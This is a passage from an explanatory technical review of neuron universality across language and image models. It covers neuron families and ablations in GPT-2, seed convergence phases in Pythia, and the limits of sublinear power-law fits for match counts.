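Depth specialization describes which layers a neuron's matches are in, not how many neurons have a match. The paper has no table showing the share of neurons with matches in each layer, so it does not show whether agreement in GPT-2 is highest near the input, as it is in image networks. The paper does describe which kinds of universal neurons occur at different depths.

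To sort the neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token with a yes or a no, for example for whether it contains a digit. The score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activations that the label removes:

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

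Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label, $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens labelled yes, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. A score of 1 means the neuron has one fixed value on all the yes tokens and another on all the no tokens. A score of 0 means the label doesn't help predict the activation.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
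| Position | How far the token is from the start of the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Most often layers 4–6 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular part of the network |
| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as medical text or places in Japan | No location given |

The layer numbers start from 0, so layers 4–6 are about a fifth of the way through GPT-2 medium.

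Unigram neurons are the most common family. They include alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to a single letter as a token and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Universal alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 English letters. Many unigram neurons have near duplicates, but two neurons for the same word may respond differently to its various tokens. The word "on", for instance, has separate tokens depending on its capitalization and whether a space comes before it.

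It is odd that a model needs such neurons, because each token's vector already identifies the token. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the early neurons extend this vector with more information than it could hold alone. Position neurons are odd for the same reason, since GPT-2 also learns a vector for each position.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found a similar arrangement in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Many active neurons in the early layers detected single tokens or short token sequences. The study did not match neurons across models, so it provides evidence for where unigram neurons are located but not for their universality.

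This list of neuron families is incomplete. Tests based on vocabulary and grammar easily find unigram and syntax neurons, but topics are harder to label automatically. For topics, Gurnee and colleagues used the Pile's source labels and categories they had named by hand, and they expected to have missed many interpretable neurons.

### Late neurons that promote or suppress tokens

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons are easiest to understand by their effect on the model's output. The model multiplies its final vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Each neuron adds a multiple of its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ to the running vector, so $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ approximates the neuron's direct effect on every logit.

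Gurnee and colleagues found three patterns in these effects. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a coherent set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for instance by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing those that don't.

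The shape of the distribution of logit effects identifies each type. Prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis because they strongly affect a few tokens. The skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons have high variance because they affect most of the vocabulary.

These measures need only the weights, so Gurnee and colleagues could apply them to every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about halfway through the network, then the balance shifted abruptly towards suppression neurons at the end. The pattern was much the same in every seed, and largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This agreement is looser than a neuron match because it requires only that similar types of neuron occur at similar depths.

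Suppression neurons were active much more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the probability of a year, for example, is more active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain. Several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens could then together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one alone.

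### Neurons that act inside the model

Some neurons have a recognisable role even though they neither detect an obvious feature nor promote particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found one, neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, by looking for large weights. Its weights are among the largest in the model, but its direct effect on the logits varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron.

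They attribute this to the final layer normalisation, which divides the last vector by its standard deviation before the model computes the logits. The neuron adds a large component that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero. This increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else in the vector. The logits move closer together while their order stays mostly the same, and the model's prediction becomes less certain. Entropy is the standard measure of this uncertainty, so they called the neuron an entropy neuron.

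To test the explanation, they fixed the neuron's activation at various values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the entropy neuron's activation greatly increased the normalisation scale and the entropy. A neuron in the previous layer, with output weights in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886), had the reverse effect. GPT-2 small had an even clearer pair. The intervention does not prove that the model uses these neurons to regulate confidence, and in some cases a higher activation lowered the entropy. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later studied entropy neurons in more detail in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

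Other neurons appear to switch attention heads off. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the current and earlier tokens and adds up what it reads from them. Many heads direct most of their attention to the BOS token, which carries no information about the text. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, what the head reads from BOS is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to BOS contributes almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues removed the contribution of one layer-4 neuron from the input of a head in layer 5. When the neuron was active, removing this contribution reduced the head's attention to BOS and made the head's output larger.

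## Matched neurons over the course of training

Gurnee and colleagues compared finished models. Researchers can also compare checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training. A model's predictions improve from one checkpoint to the next while its number of neurons stays the same, so size can't explain any change in the share of neurons that match across models.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* makes this comparison for the five GPT-2 small models from Stanford CRFM, after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of their 400,000 training steps. The inputs were 5 million tokens from the Pile, and model a was again the reference. The paper scores each neuron separately against models b, c, d and e, using the same excess correlation, which is the amount by which a neuron's correlation with its best match exceeds its correlation with its best match in a rotated layer. This gives four sets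 of universal neurons per checkpoint. The shares below are averages across models, and the counts are those shares multiplied by the model's 36,864 neurons.

| Threshold | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.58% (3,532) | 10.99% (4,051) | 11.33% (4,177) |
| 0.5 | 4.74% (1,747) | 5.56% (2,050) | 5.71% (2,105) |
| 0.6 | 2.00% (737) | 2.35% (866) | 2.41% (888) |

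At the usual threshold of 0.5, the share rises by about a fifth between the first and last of these checkpoints. The paper calls this increase steady, but about 85% of it comes in the first interval. The increase slows in the same way at the other two thresholds.

The paper also claims that universal neurons appear early and that their growth is strongest in deeper layers. "Early" means within the first quarter of training, because there is no earlier checkpoint. The published numbers provide little support for the claim about deeper layers, since the table cited for it does not separate the layers and the layer-by-layer plots show quantities other than match counts.

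The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in the finished model, so the difference does not show that matches disappear in the last quarter of training. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over four models before applying the threshold of 0.5. A neuron with scores of 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45 is not universal by their method, but counts as universal in one of the four comparisons in the 2025 paper. Averaging lifts some other neurons over the threshold, but far more neurons score just below 0.5 than just above it, so separate comparisons probably give a higher share. The 2025 paper also used a text sample 20 times smaller. This matters most for neurons that detect rare inputs, since a neuron active on one token in a million would be active only about five times in the sample.

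The rise from 4.74% to 5.71% is still some evidence that networks of a fixed size come to share more neurons as they improve. But it doesn't show how closely the percentage follows performance, because the paper doesn't give the models' loss (their prediction error) at each checkpoint. Performance also improves with longer training here, and the two may affect matching separately.

### How many universal neurons stay universal

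A stable share could hide a lot of turnover, with some neurons losing their matches as others gain them. The paper therefore measures persistence, the probability that a neuron is universal at a later checkpoint $t_2$ given that it was universal at an earlier one $t_1$:

$$P_{\text{persist}} = P(\text{universal at } t_2 \mid \text{universal at } t_1) = \frac{|U_{t_1}\cap U_{t_2}|}{|U_{t_1}|}$$

Here $U_t$ is the set of universal neurons at checkpoint $t$. For a single layer, the calculation is the same but includes only that layer's neurons.

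Persistence was over 80%. If universal status were reassigned at random at every checkpoint, persistence would be only about 6%, so the same neurons tend to stay universal. Even with a persistence of exactly 80%, though, 410 of the 2,050 universal neurons at 200,000 steps would still lose that status by 300,000 steps, while 465 others would gain it, for a net increase of only 55.

Some of this turnover probably comes from the threshold. At every checkpoint, about 58% of the universal neurons score between 0.5 and 0.6, so a small drop can take them below the threshold. Since more than 80% still persist, most scores must change little between checkpoints.

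Persistence was lowest in layers 2–5 and above 90% in the last two layers, 10 and 11. The paper's explanation is that deeper universal neurons encode stable, task-relevant features. Another possibility is that they start with higher scores. If most of a layer's universal neurons scored 0.8, few would stop being universal even if their scores drifted as much as those in other layers.

The formula also doesn't measure what a neuron responds to, so a neuron that switched from one widely shared feature to another would count as persistent even though its old match had disappeared.

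### Removing universal neurons

The paper also tests whether universal neurons matter to the model's predictions, using ablation. This means setting the outputs of chosen neurons to zero while the model runs and measuring how much its predictions change. One measure is the increase in loss. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and ablated predictions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{x} p(x)\,\bigl[\log p(x)-\log q(x)\bigr]$$

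Here $p(x)$ is the probability the intact model gives token $x$ at one position in the text, $q(x)$ is the probability after ablation, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The paper averages the divergence over all positions in its sample. The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that comes next in the text, but the divergence also depends on how the probabilities of the other tokens change.

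Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss. Zeroing the non-universal neurons, as a control, had little effect at any checkpoint. The paper plots the sizes of these effects but does not give exact numbers. The pattern was similar at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6.

The control result is hard to believe as described. The paper says the control ablation covered *all* non-universal neurons, which at 300,000 steps would be about 34,800 of the 36,864. If removing them barely changed the predictions, GPT-2 small could do without 94% of its MLP neurons. That would be more remarkable than the importance of universal neurons, yet the paper doesn't discuss it. A useful check would be to zero every MLP neuron and compare the damage with that from zeroing only the universal ones. If the control was really a smaller sample of non-universal neurons, the comparison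 with universal neurons depends on the sample's size and how the researchers chose it.

Using zero as the replacement value makes the result more puzzling. Pochinkov (2024) proposes replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value instead, because an unusual value can itself do damage. Universal neurons in GPT-2 have strongly negative pre-activations on most tokens, so their outputs are usually close to zero. Other neurons are active more often, and zeroing tens of thousands of them should remove a large, fairly constant part of every layer's output. Any damage from using zero should therefore occur mainly in the control group.

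### Why the first layer stood out

In single-layer ablations, zeroing the universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than zeroing those in any deeper layer. The paper suggests that these first-layer neurons encode critical low-level information.

This is plausible because Gurnee and colleagues found that many of the early universal neurons are unigram neurons, which add information to each token's vector that every later layer receives. Without this information, the model may confuse tokens it needs to distinguish, and the errors can grow through the eleven remaining layers.

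If the control is reliable, the first layer's early position alone doesn't explain the effect. Zeroing that layer's non-universal neurons would also disturb all the later layers, but the paper reports that this changed little. The number of neurons removed might explain part of the effect, because each ablation zeroed all of a layer's universal neurons and the first layer may have had the most. The paper doesn't adjust for this.

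### Matching or large weights?

Universal neurons also have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, as Gurnee and colleagues found. That could explain the ablation result without any special role for matching. Zeroing a set of neurons $S$ changes the output of their layer by

$$\Delta = -\sum_{i\in S} a_i\,w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its vector of output weights. For the same activation, a neuron with weights twice as large makes twice the difference to the layer's output, whether or not another network has a similar neuron.

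Universal neurons may still matter because of their large weights, but the ablation can't show that a universal neuron matters more than a non-universal neuron of equal strength. To test that, researchers would need to pair each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer whose contribution $a_i w_i$ is about as large on average, then remove equal numbers of each. Matching the weights alone wouldn't be enough, because universal neurons are active less often. The paper describes no such control.

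Universal neurons could also seem more important than they are because many have near duplicates in the same model. Removing all universal neurons removes the duplicates together, whereas removing a sample of other neurons might leave behind some that do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such redundant paths complicate ablation studies.

The other property involves the BOS token at the start of each text. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium respond to this token. If GPT-2 small has similar neurons, zeroing them could disrupt the attention heads that use BOS to switch off. The loss would then rise for a reason unrelated to any feature of the text.

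On this evidence, universal neurons as a group probably matter to GPT-2 small, especially in the first layer. The experiment doesn't show that they matter because they are universal, or that the other neurons matter little.

### Agreement between the models' outputs

Researchers can also follow agreement between seeds without looking at any neurons. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely models agree on the next token. For a context $s_{<t}$, meaning the text before position $t$, they define convergence as

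$$\operatorname{conv}(s_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\bigl[-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid s_{<t})\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\theta'}$ are the predictions of two models that differ only in their random seed. The minus sign makes higher values mean closer agreement, up to a maximum of 0. They averaged this over contexts covering 4,662 tokens of the Pile, for five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Their checkpoints begin at step 0, so they could observe the early training that the GPT-2 study missed.

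They found four phases:

| Phase | Approximate steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | Almost constant | Giving all tokens similar probabilities |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | Rises steeply | Learning how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | Falls steeply | Starting to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Improving their use of context |

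The third phase is surprising because the models become less alike even though their loss falls throughout training. This can happen if they learn things in different orders. Suppose two models start by predicting every token from its overall frequency. If one then learns to complete addresses and the other learns to complete recipes, both improve, but their predictions now differ on addresses and recipes, where they used to match.

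The last phase begins at about the time induction heads form. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help stabilise training, although the only evidence is the coincidence in timing. Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged and ended training with about as much agreement as they had at the start.

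The pattern was broadly the same when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words, also showed the last two phases, but it has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so the first two can't be observed. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

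Agreement also varied by token. By the end of training, the models agreed relatively well on common tokens and function words, such as determiners and prepositions. On rare tokens, they agreed less than before training began. Among the examples in the paper, the divergence was 0.013 for the word ending "ptions" and 2.87 for "LEY".

### Why similar outputs need not mean matched neurons

In the first two phases, similar outputs are weak evidence that models have matching neurons. At step 0, the models give similar predictions because their random weights favour no token strongly, and they have not yet learned any features. Agreement then peaks while the models are mostly reproducing token frequencies. This requires few, if any, matched neurons, because a model can do it by giving tokens the same scores in every context, without a neuron that detects anything in the text.

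Later in training, the models do need to detect features, but they can reach the same predictions with different neurons, as the wheel and fur example showed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that even within a single model, circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, can vary considerably in size during training while the algorithm stays the same.

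Matched neurons can affect their models' outputs differently. Two models might each have a neuron that responds to the token after a comma, but the neuron could make "and" more likely in one model and less likely in the other. Their activations would still correlate perfectly, because the correlation doesn't depend on the output weights.

Agreement in outputs and the share of matched neurons both rise later in training, at least in the larger Pythia models and GPT-2 small, respectively. But they may change in opposite directions as models get larger. Fehlauer and colleagues found closer final agreement between larger models, while Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller share of matched neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. These results come from different model families, and neither study measured both quantities. Measuring both in the Pythia runs, which have 154 checkpoints each,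 would allow a direct comparison.

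## Counting matches in models from 80 million to 30 billion parameters

The GPT-2 studies compared copies of one design at no more than two sizes. Very few large models come with copies trained from several random seeds, so counting matches across a wide range of sizes means comparing models from different families. These models differ in design and training data as well as starting weights. The method for comparing them comes from work on image models.

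### Matching image models through a generator

*Rosetta Neurons* searched eight image models for shared neurons. Five of them take pictures as input (three versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50 and two transformers). Their training used class labels, captions or no labels. The other three (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which turn random numbers into pictures.

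A GAN cannot take a photograph as input, so the paper compared it with other models using images the GAN generated. The GAN generated 1,600 images while its activations were recorded, and the other model then processed the same images. This gave each neuron an activation map for every image, and the paper correlated the maps across all images and positions. It kept a pair of neurons if each was among the other's five nearest neighbours. If a GAN neuron had a partner in each of the other models, the paper grouped it with all its partners.

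Because the GAN is the hub, two neurons can be in the same group without resembling each other much. If both correlate at 0.9 with the GAN neuron, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. If both correlate at 0.7 with the GAN neuron, it could be slightly below zero.

Many groups had nearly the same activation maps. The paper merged these by matching the GAN with itself and counting GAN neurons among each other's nearest neighbours as one concept. About 50 concepts typically remained for a dataset. Some were objects or parts of objects, such as a fish, a hand or a dog's nose, and others were contours, shading or the colour red. None came from human labels. The 50 are merged concepts, so this number is not comparable with the match counts for GPT-2.

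The paper warns that correlation can produce misleading matches. In one picture of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, a neuron in StyleGAN-XL and its match in a ResNet-50 were both active where the tongue would usually be. They may respond to what usually surrounds a tongue as well as to the tongue itself.

The method also failed on diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. One possible explanation in the paper is that the partly finished picture each step receives determines the result more than any single neuron does. The neurons would then mostly edit that picture, which makes it harder to find one that stands for a particular part of it.

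### From finding matches to counting them

Dravid and colleagues adapted the method to count matches in models of increasing size. For language models, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take two models of roughly equal size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B.
2. Run both on the same 10 million tokens from the Pile's validation set.
3. Line up the activations at the boundaries that both tokenizers share, and correlate the neurons of one model with those of the other.
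4. Count the pairs in which each neuron is the other's single nearest neighbour.

The shared boundaries are positions in the text's bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so the method can compare any two tokenizers, even if their vocabularies differ. Because the method requires the single nearest neighbour ($k=1$, instead of 5), no neuron can be in more than one pair, and near-duplicate neurons inflate the count less than under the best-partner rule.

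The language models came from the open Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. All were base models, meaning they had finished their initial training on text but had not been trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations.

Each pair of image models included a diffusion model, which generated the 50,000 pictures used for matching. The other model came from OpenCLIP, which learns to connect pictures with captions, or from DINOv2 or Pixio, which learn from pictures without labels. A model that cuts a 224-pixel-wide picture into 16-pixel patches has a 14-by-14 grid of activations, and one with 14-pixel patches has a 16-by-16 grid. Interpolating the smaller grid to 16 by 16 gives 12.8 million positions across the 50,000 pictures, about as many as in the language comparisons.

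These diffusion models generate a picture in a single step, so they never take a partly finished one as input. They have matched neurons, which is consistent with the explanation for the earlier failure but doesn't prove it, because they also differ from the earlier diffusion models in other ways.

Matching two models of about 100 million parameters took half an hour on eight graphics processors, and matching two models of about 30 billion took a day.

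### The match count grows more slowly than the network

Each combination of families gives one curve, with a point for each size at which suitable models existed. The table lists all ten combinations. "Diffusion" stands for whichever diffusion model was a suitable size.

| Families | Points | Approximate range of sizes (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OPT | 6 | 125 million to 13 billion |
| OPT, Qwen2.5 | 5 | 1.3 to 32 billion |
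| Pythia, GPT-2 | 3 | 124 million to 1.5 billion |
| Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 | 3 | 124 million to 1.5 billion |
| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.3 to 14 billion |
| Diffusion, OpenCLIP | 5 | 0.1 to 5 billion |
| Diffusion, Pixio | 5 | 0.1 to 5 billion |
| Diffusion, DINOv2 | 3 | 0.1 to 1 billion |
| Diffusion, Pixio, OpenCLIP | 5 | 0.1 to 5 billion |
| Diffusion, DINOv2, OpenCLIP | 3 | 0.1 to 1 billion |

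The match count followed a sublinear power law:

$$R(N) = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{R(N)}{N} = c\,N^{\alpha-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons in the network, $R(N)$ is the match count, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each curve. The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.5 to 0.7. Because it is between 0 and 1, the match count rises with network size while the share of neurons that match falls. The fits had an $R^2$ of about 0.99, where 1 would mean every point lay exactly on the curve.

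The match counts themselves appear only in charts, but the exponents are enough to work out how much they change. Going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million, roughly the span of the language models, is a 50-fold increase:

| Exponent | Match count multiplied by | Match share falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 14% of its earlier value |
| 0.6 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 31% |

With an exponent of 0.6, the larger network has about ten times as many matched neurons, but their share of the network is only about a fifth as large.

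The exponent applies to neurons. Growth looks slower when measured in parameters, because larger transformers have wider layers and therefore more weights per neuron. Between the smallest and largest language models, parameters increase about 240-fold. If neurons increase 50-fold over the same range, an exponent of 0.6 for neurons is equivalent to about 0.43 for parameters.

This growth contrasts with the fall that Gurnee and colleagues found. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would give GPT-2 medium 1.6 to 2 times as many matches as GPT-2 small. The two studies used different matching rules and different kinds of partner model, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

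Models along the curves differ in more than size. On the image curves that reach 5 billion parameters, the three smaller diffusion models come from one family and the two largest from two others, so the design changes as the models grow. The input images change too, because the diffusion model generates them. The Pythia models have fewer such differences, since every size trained on the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens. More training data therefore can't explain any growth on the Pythia side of a comparison, though the larger Pythia models also predict text better.

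The figure of 30 billion parameters comes from a single pair, OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. The next largest pair has less than half as many.

### Untrained networks and shuffled inputs

Because the mutual rule has no minimum correlation, some matches arise by chance, and a simple calculation shows how many there could be. Suppose both networks have $n$ neurons and every correlation between them is an independent random number. A pair is a match if its correlation is the largest of the $2n-1$ entries in its row and column of the table. The chance of that is $1/(2n-1)$, and there are $n^2$ pairs, so the expected number of matches is

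$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}.$$

Two networks of 40,000 neurons would have about 20,000 matches by chance. Half of all neurons would match at every size, so the number of matches would grow in proportion to the network, with an exponent of 1.

Dravid and colleagues ran two null tests to measure how many matches appear by chance. In one, they applied the whole procedure to untrained networks of different sizes. These networks process the same inputs and have as many candidate partners as trained ones, but they have learned nothing. They concluded from the results that the scaling trend does not simply come from the architecture, the random starting weights or the larger number of candidates in bigger networks.

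In the other test, the researchers kept the trained networks but randomly shuffled the token positions for one of the two models before computing the correlations. Each neuron kept the same set of activation values, but its activation on one token was compared with a neuron's activation on an unrelated token in the other model. They repeated this with three random orders at each model size.

Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. With 10 million positions, the correlation between two unrelated neurons is typically around 0.0003, so these matches don't reflect any real similarity. There are far fewer of them than the calculation above suggests, probably because neurons within a network are correlated with one another, and reordering all of a model's activations together preserves those correlations. Many neurons in one network then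 have the same nearest neighbour in the other, and that neighbour can match only one of them.

The shuffled test rules out the worst possibility, that most of the counted matches arose by chance from searching a huge table. It also shows why the chance level has to be measured on the real networks, since that level depends on how strongly the neurons within each network are correlated, which may change with network size.

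Neither test addresses rotated layers like those in the wheel and fur example, where some neurons would be mutual nearest neighbours without being real counterparts. Shuffling removes all the shared information, so it can't show how many such matches there are. Gurnee and colleagues designed their rotated baseline to estimate that number. Applying it to the mutual rule at each model size would show whether the matches it removes are a constant fraction of the total. If they are, the exponent would stay the same.

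### Looser matching and three-way matches

Dravid and colleagues also varied $k$ for one language curve (Pythia with OPT) and one image curve (diffusion models with OpenCLIP). Two neurons match if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, so increasing $k$ kept every existing pair and added new ones. The exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1. This fits their theory of limited neuron capacity, which predicts that increasing $k$ changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent $\alpha$.

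This makes it unlikely that the sublinear growth occurs only at $k=1$. However, the check doesn't cover other kinds of rules, such as those that require a minimum correlation. A neuron whose best partner has a correlation of only 0.2 can match under any value of $k$, but it would fail the threshold that Gurnee and colleagues used. If the typical correlation of matched pairs changes with model size, a rule with a threshold could give a different exponent.

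Four of the ten curves count neurons shared by three families. A neuron might match in Pythia and OPT because of something particular to those two families, such as an overlap in their training data, but that is less likely to explain a match in Qwen2.5 as well. The three-family counts also grew sublinearly, so the trend doesn't depend on one pair of families.

The ten curves are not independent evidence, though. The language runs use 21 models in 21 combinations, and many models appear several times. OPT-1.3B, for example, contributes a point to four of the five language curves, so an unusually large number of shareable neurons in that model would affect all four.

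### The DINOv3 exception

One family, DINOv3, did not fit the pattern. Dravid and colleagues matched it with diffusion models in the same way as the other image models, but its match counts did not consistently rise with model size, and there was no clear power law. Match counts for its predecessor, DINOv2, followed the usual trend.

They suspect a change in how DINOv3 learns. According to *DINOv3* (2025), very long training improved the models on tasks that concern the whole picture, but made them worse at tasks that require a judgement about each part, such as outlining objects. The paper traced this decline to patches from unrelated parts of a picture, which had increasingly similar features after about 600,000 training steps.

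The remedy was an extra training objective called Gram anchoring. It compares the model in training with an earlier checkpoint of its teacher, a companion model that supplies the training targets, saved before the patch features had degraded. Write the features of all patches in a picture as a matrix $X$, with one row for each patch, scaled to length 1. The product $XX^\top$, known as the Gram matrix, then contains the similarity of every patch to every other. Gram anchoring penalises the difference

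$$\lVert X_{\text{student}}X_{\text{student}}^\top - X_{\text{earlier}}X_{\text{earlier}}^\top\rVert_F^2$$

where the subscript $F$ means that the squared differences are added up over the whole matrix. Dravid and colleagues hypothesise that constraints of this kind, which tie a model's internal features to statistics from earlier in training, change how the model organises features in its neurons.

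The hypothesis is plausible, but the objective does not act on individual neurons directly. If $Q$ is any rotation, then

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top,$$

so the penalty is the same however the features are turned relative to the axes. Gram anchoring tells the model which patches should be similar and leaves open which coordinates make them so. It might still affect the neurons indirectly, for instance by preserving relations between patches that the model would otherwise have lost, along with the features needed to produce them.

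Some evidence suggests that the effects of Gram anchoring also vary with model size. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant whose reference was a checkpoint from the original DINO. In a base-size transformer, it substantially improved correspondence, the ability to identify the same part of an object in different views. In a larger transformer, it made properties such as appearance easier to recover from the deep layers but did not consistently improve correspondence. Such variation could disturb a scaling curve, but the paper did not count matched neurons.

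A direct test would train DINOv3 models of several sizes with and without Gram anchoring, and match both sets with the same diffusion models. Until someone does this, other differences between DINOv2 and DINOv3 remain possible explanations. Whatever the cause, the exception shows that not every large model that performs well follows sublinear growth, and a training objective may be enough to remove it.

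### How much the fits prove

Each curve has only three to six points, so an $R^2$ of 0.99 does not establish that it follows a power law. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $\alpha$. Fitting a line requires estimating two constants, which leaves a three-point curve with only one degree of freedom to test the fit.

The effect on the exponent is easy to calculate. Suppose a curve has a fitted exponent of 0.6 and an $R^2$ of exactly 0.99. The usual 95% confidence interval for the exponent is then:

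| Points on the curve | 95% interval for the exponent |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.17 to 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

The exponent is clearly below 1 for curves with five or six points. Four of the ten curves have only three points, including both curves with GPT-2 and both with DINOv2. With three points, the interval for the exponent includes both no growth and growth faster than the network, so these curves alone can't establish that growth is sublinear. They still provide some evidence because their exponents agree with those of the longer curves, although the shared models make that agreement weaker evidence.

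Even these intervals assume that the power law is correct. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues examined this assumption for cities in *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016), because researchers had fitted power laws to the relation between population and quantities such as patents or income. They point out that $R^2$ measures how much of the variation a fit accounts for, so a value near 1 is no evidence that the fitted law would be likely to produce the data. The standard fit also requires independent points with the same amount of random scatter at every size. When Leitão and colleagues changed the assumptions about scatter, some exponents changed substantially. For cinema use in European cities, the standard method gave 1.46, while a version that let the scatter vary with city size gave 1.00, which means that cinema use grows in proportion to population.

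Each point comes from one pair or triple of models, so it is unclear how much the neuron counts would vary if a model such as Pythia-1.4B were trained again. The smooth curves suggest that this variation is small compared with the effect of size, but measuring it would require repeated training runs.

A curve can also depart substantially from a power law and still have a high $R^2$. In this invented example, each network is four times as large as the one before, and the exponent between neighbouring networks falls from 0.75 to 0.45:

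| Neurons | Matches | Exponent since the previous size | Matches on the fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,110 |
| 160,000 | 2,828 | 0.75 | 2,549 |
| 640,000 | 6,498 | 0.60 | 5,856 |
| 2,560,000 | 12,126 | 0.45 | 13,454 |

The best power law has an exponent of 0.6 and an $R^2$ of 0.99, even though the growth is clearly slowing. The fit misses every point by about 10%, which is small compared with the twelvefold rise in the count. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) gives a similar warning about fitting power laws to distributions, where small samples from quite different distributions can appear to follow a power law and give a high $R^2$.

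$R^2$ depends on whether a researcher fits the count or the share. For the same four networks, fitting the share gives exactly the same errors but an $R^2$ of 0.97, because the share varies less than the count.

These problems cast more doubt on the exact form of the law than on the direction of the trend. The share of matching neurons falls if their count grows more slowly than the total number of neurons, and the longer curves show this for both language and image models. The claim that one exponent holds over the whole range is weaker. Distinguishing a power law from growth that gradually slows would take many more model sizes, or several training runs at each size.

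The difference matters most for predictions about larger models. If the exponent in the invented example kept falling by 0.15 with every fourfold increase in size, it would reach zero after three more steps. The fitted power law would then predict about seven times too many matches. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found a similar problem in scaling laws for a model's loss. On four published sets of training runs, they looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's curve. At 300 times the largest training compute, these curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

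Their curves had five constants, which leaves much more room for fits to disagree than the two constants in the law for match counts. A straight-line fit on logarithmic axes also has a single best solution. The uncertainty about match counts therefore comes mainly from the choice of a power law, and a better fitting method would not remove it. The fitted curves are extrapolations for networks with 20 or 50 million neurons, and no published count has tested them at those sizes.

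## A capacity explanation for the slow growth of matches

Dravid and colleagues also propose a reason why the match count should follow a power law with an exponent below 1. In their account, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so most features have to share neurons. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they assume that the most important features get neurons nearly to themselves, and that these neurons match across networks more readily than neurons that mix features. As networks grow, more features get their own neuron, but the number of such features grows more slowly than the network.

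The fitted curves have too few points to establish a power law on their own, so extrapolating from them is safer if the capacity explanation is right.

### Superposition in toy models

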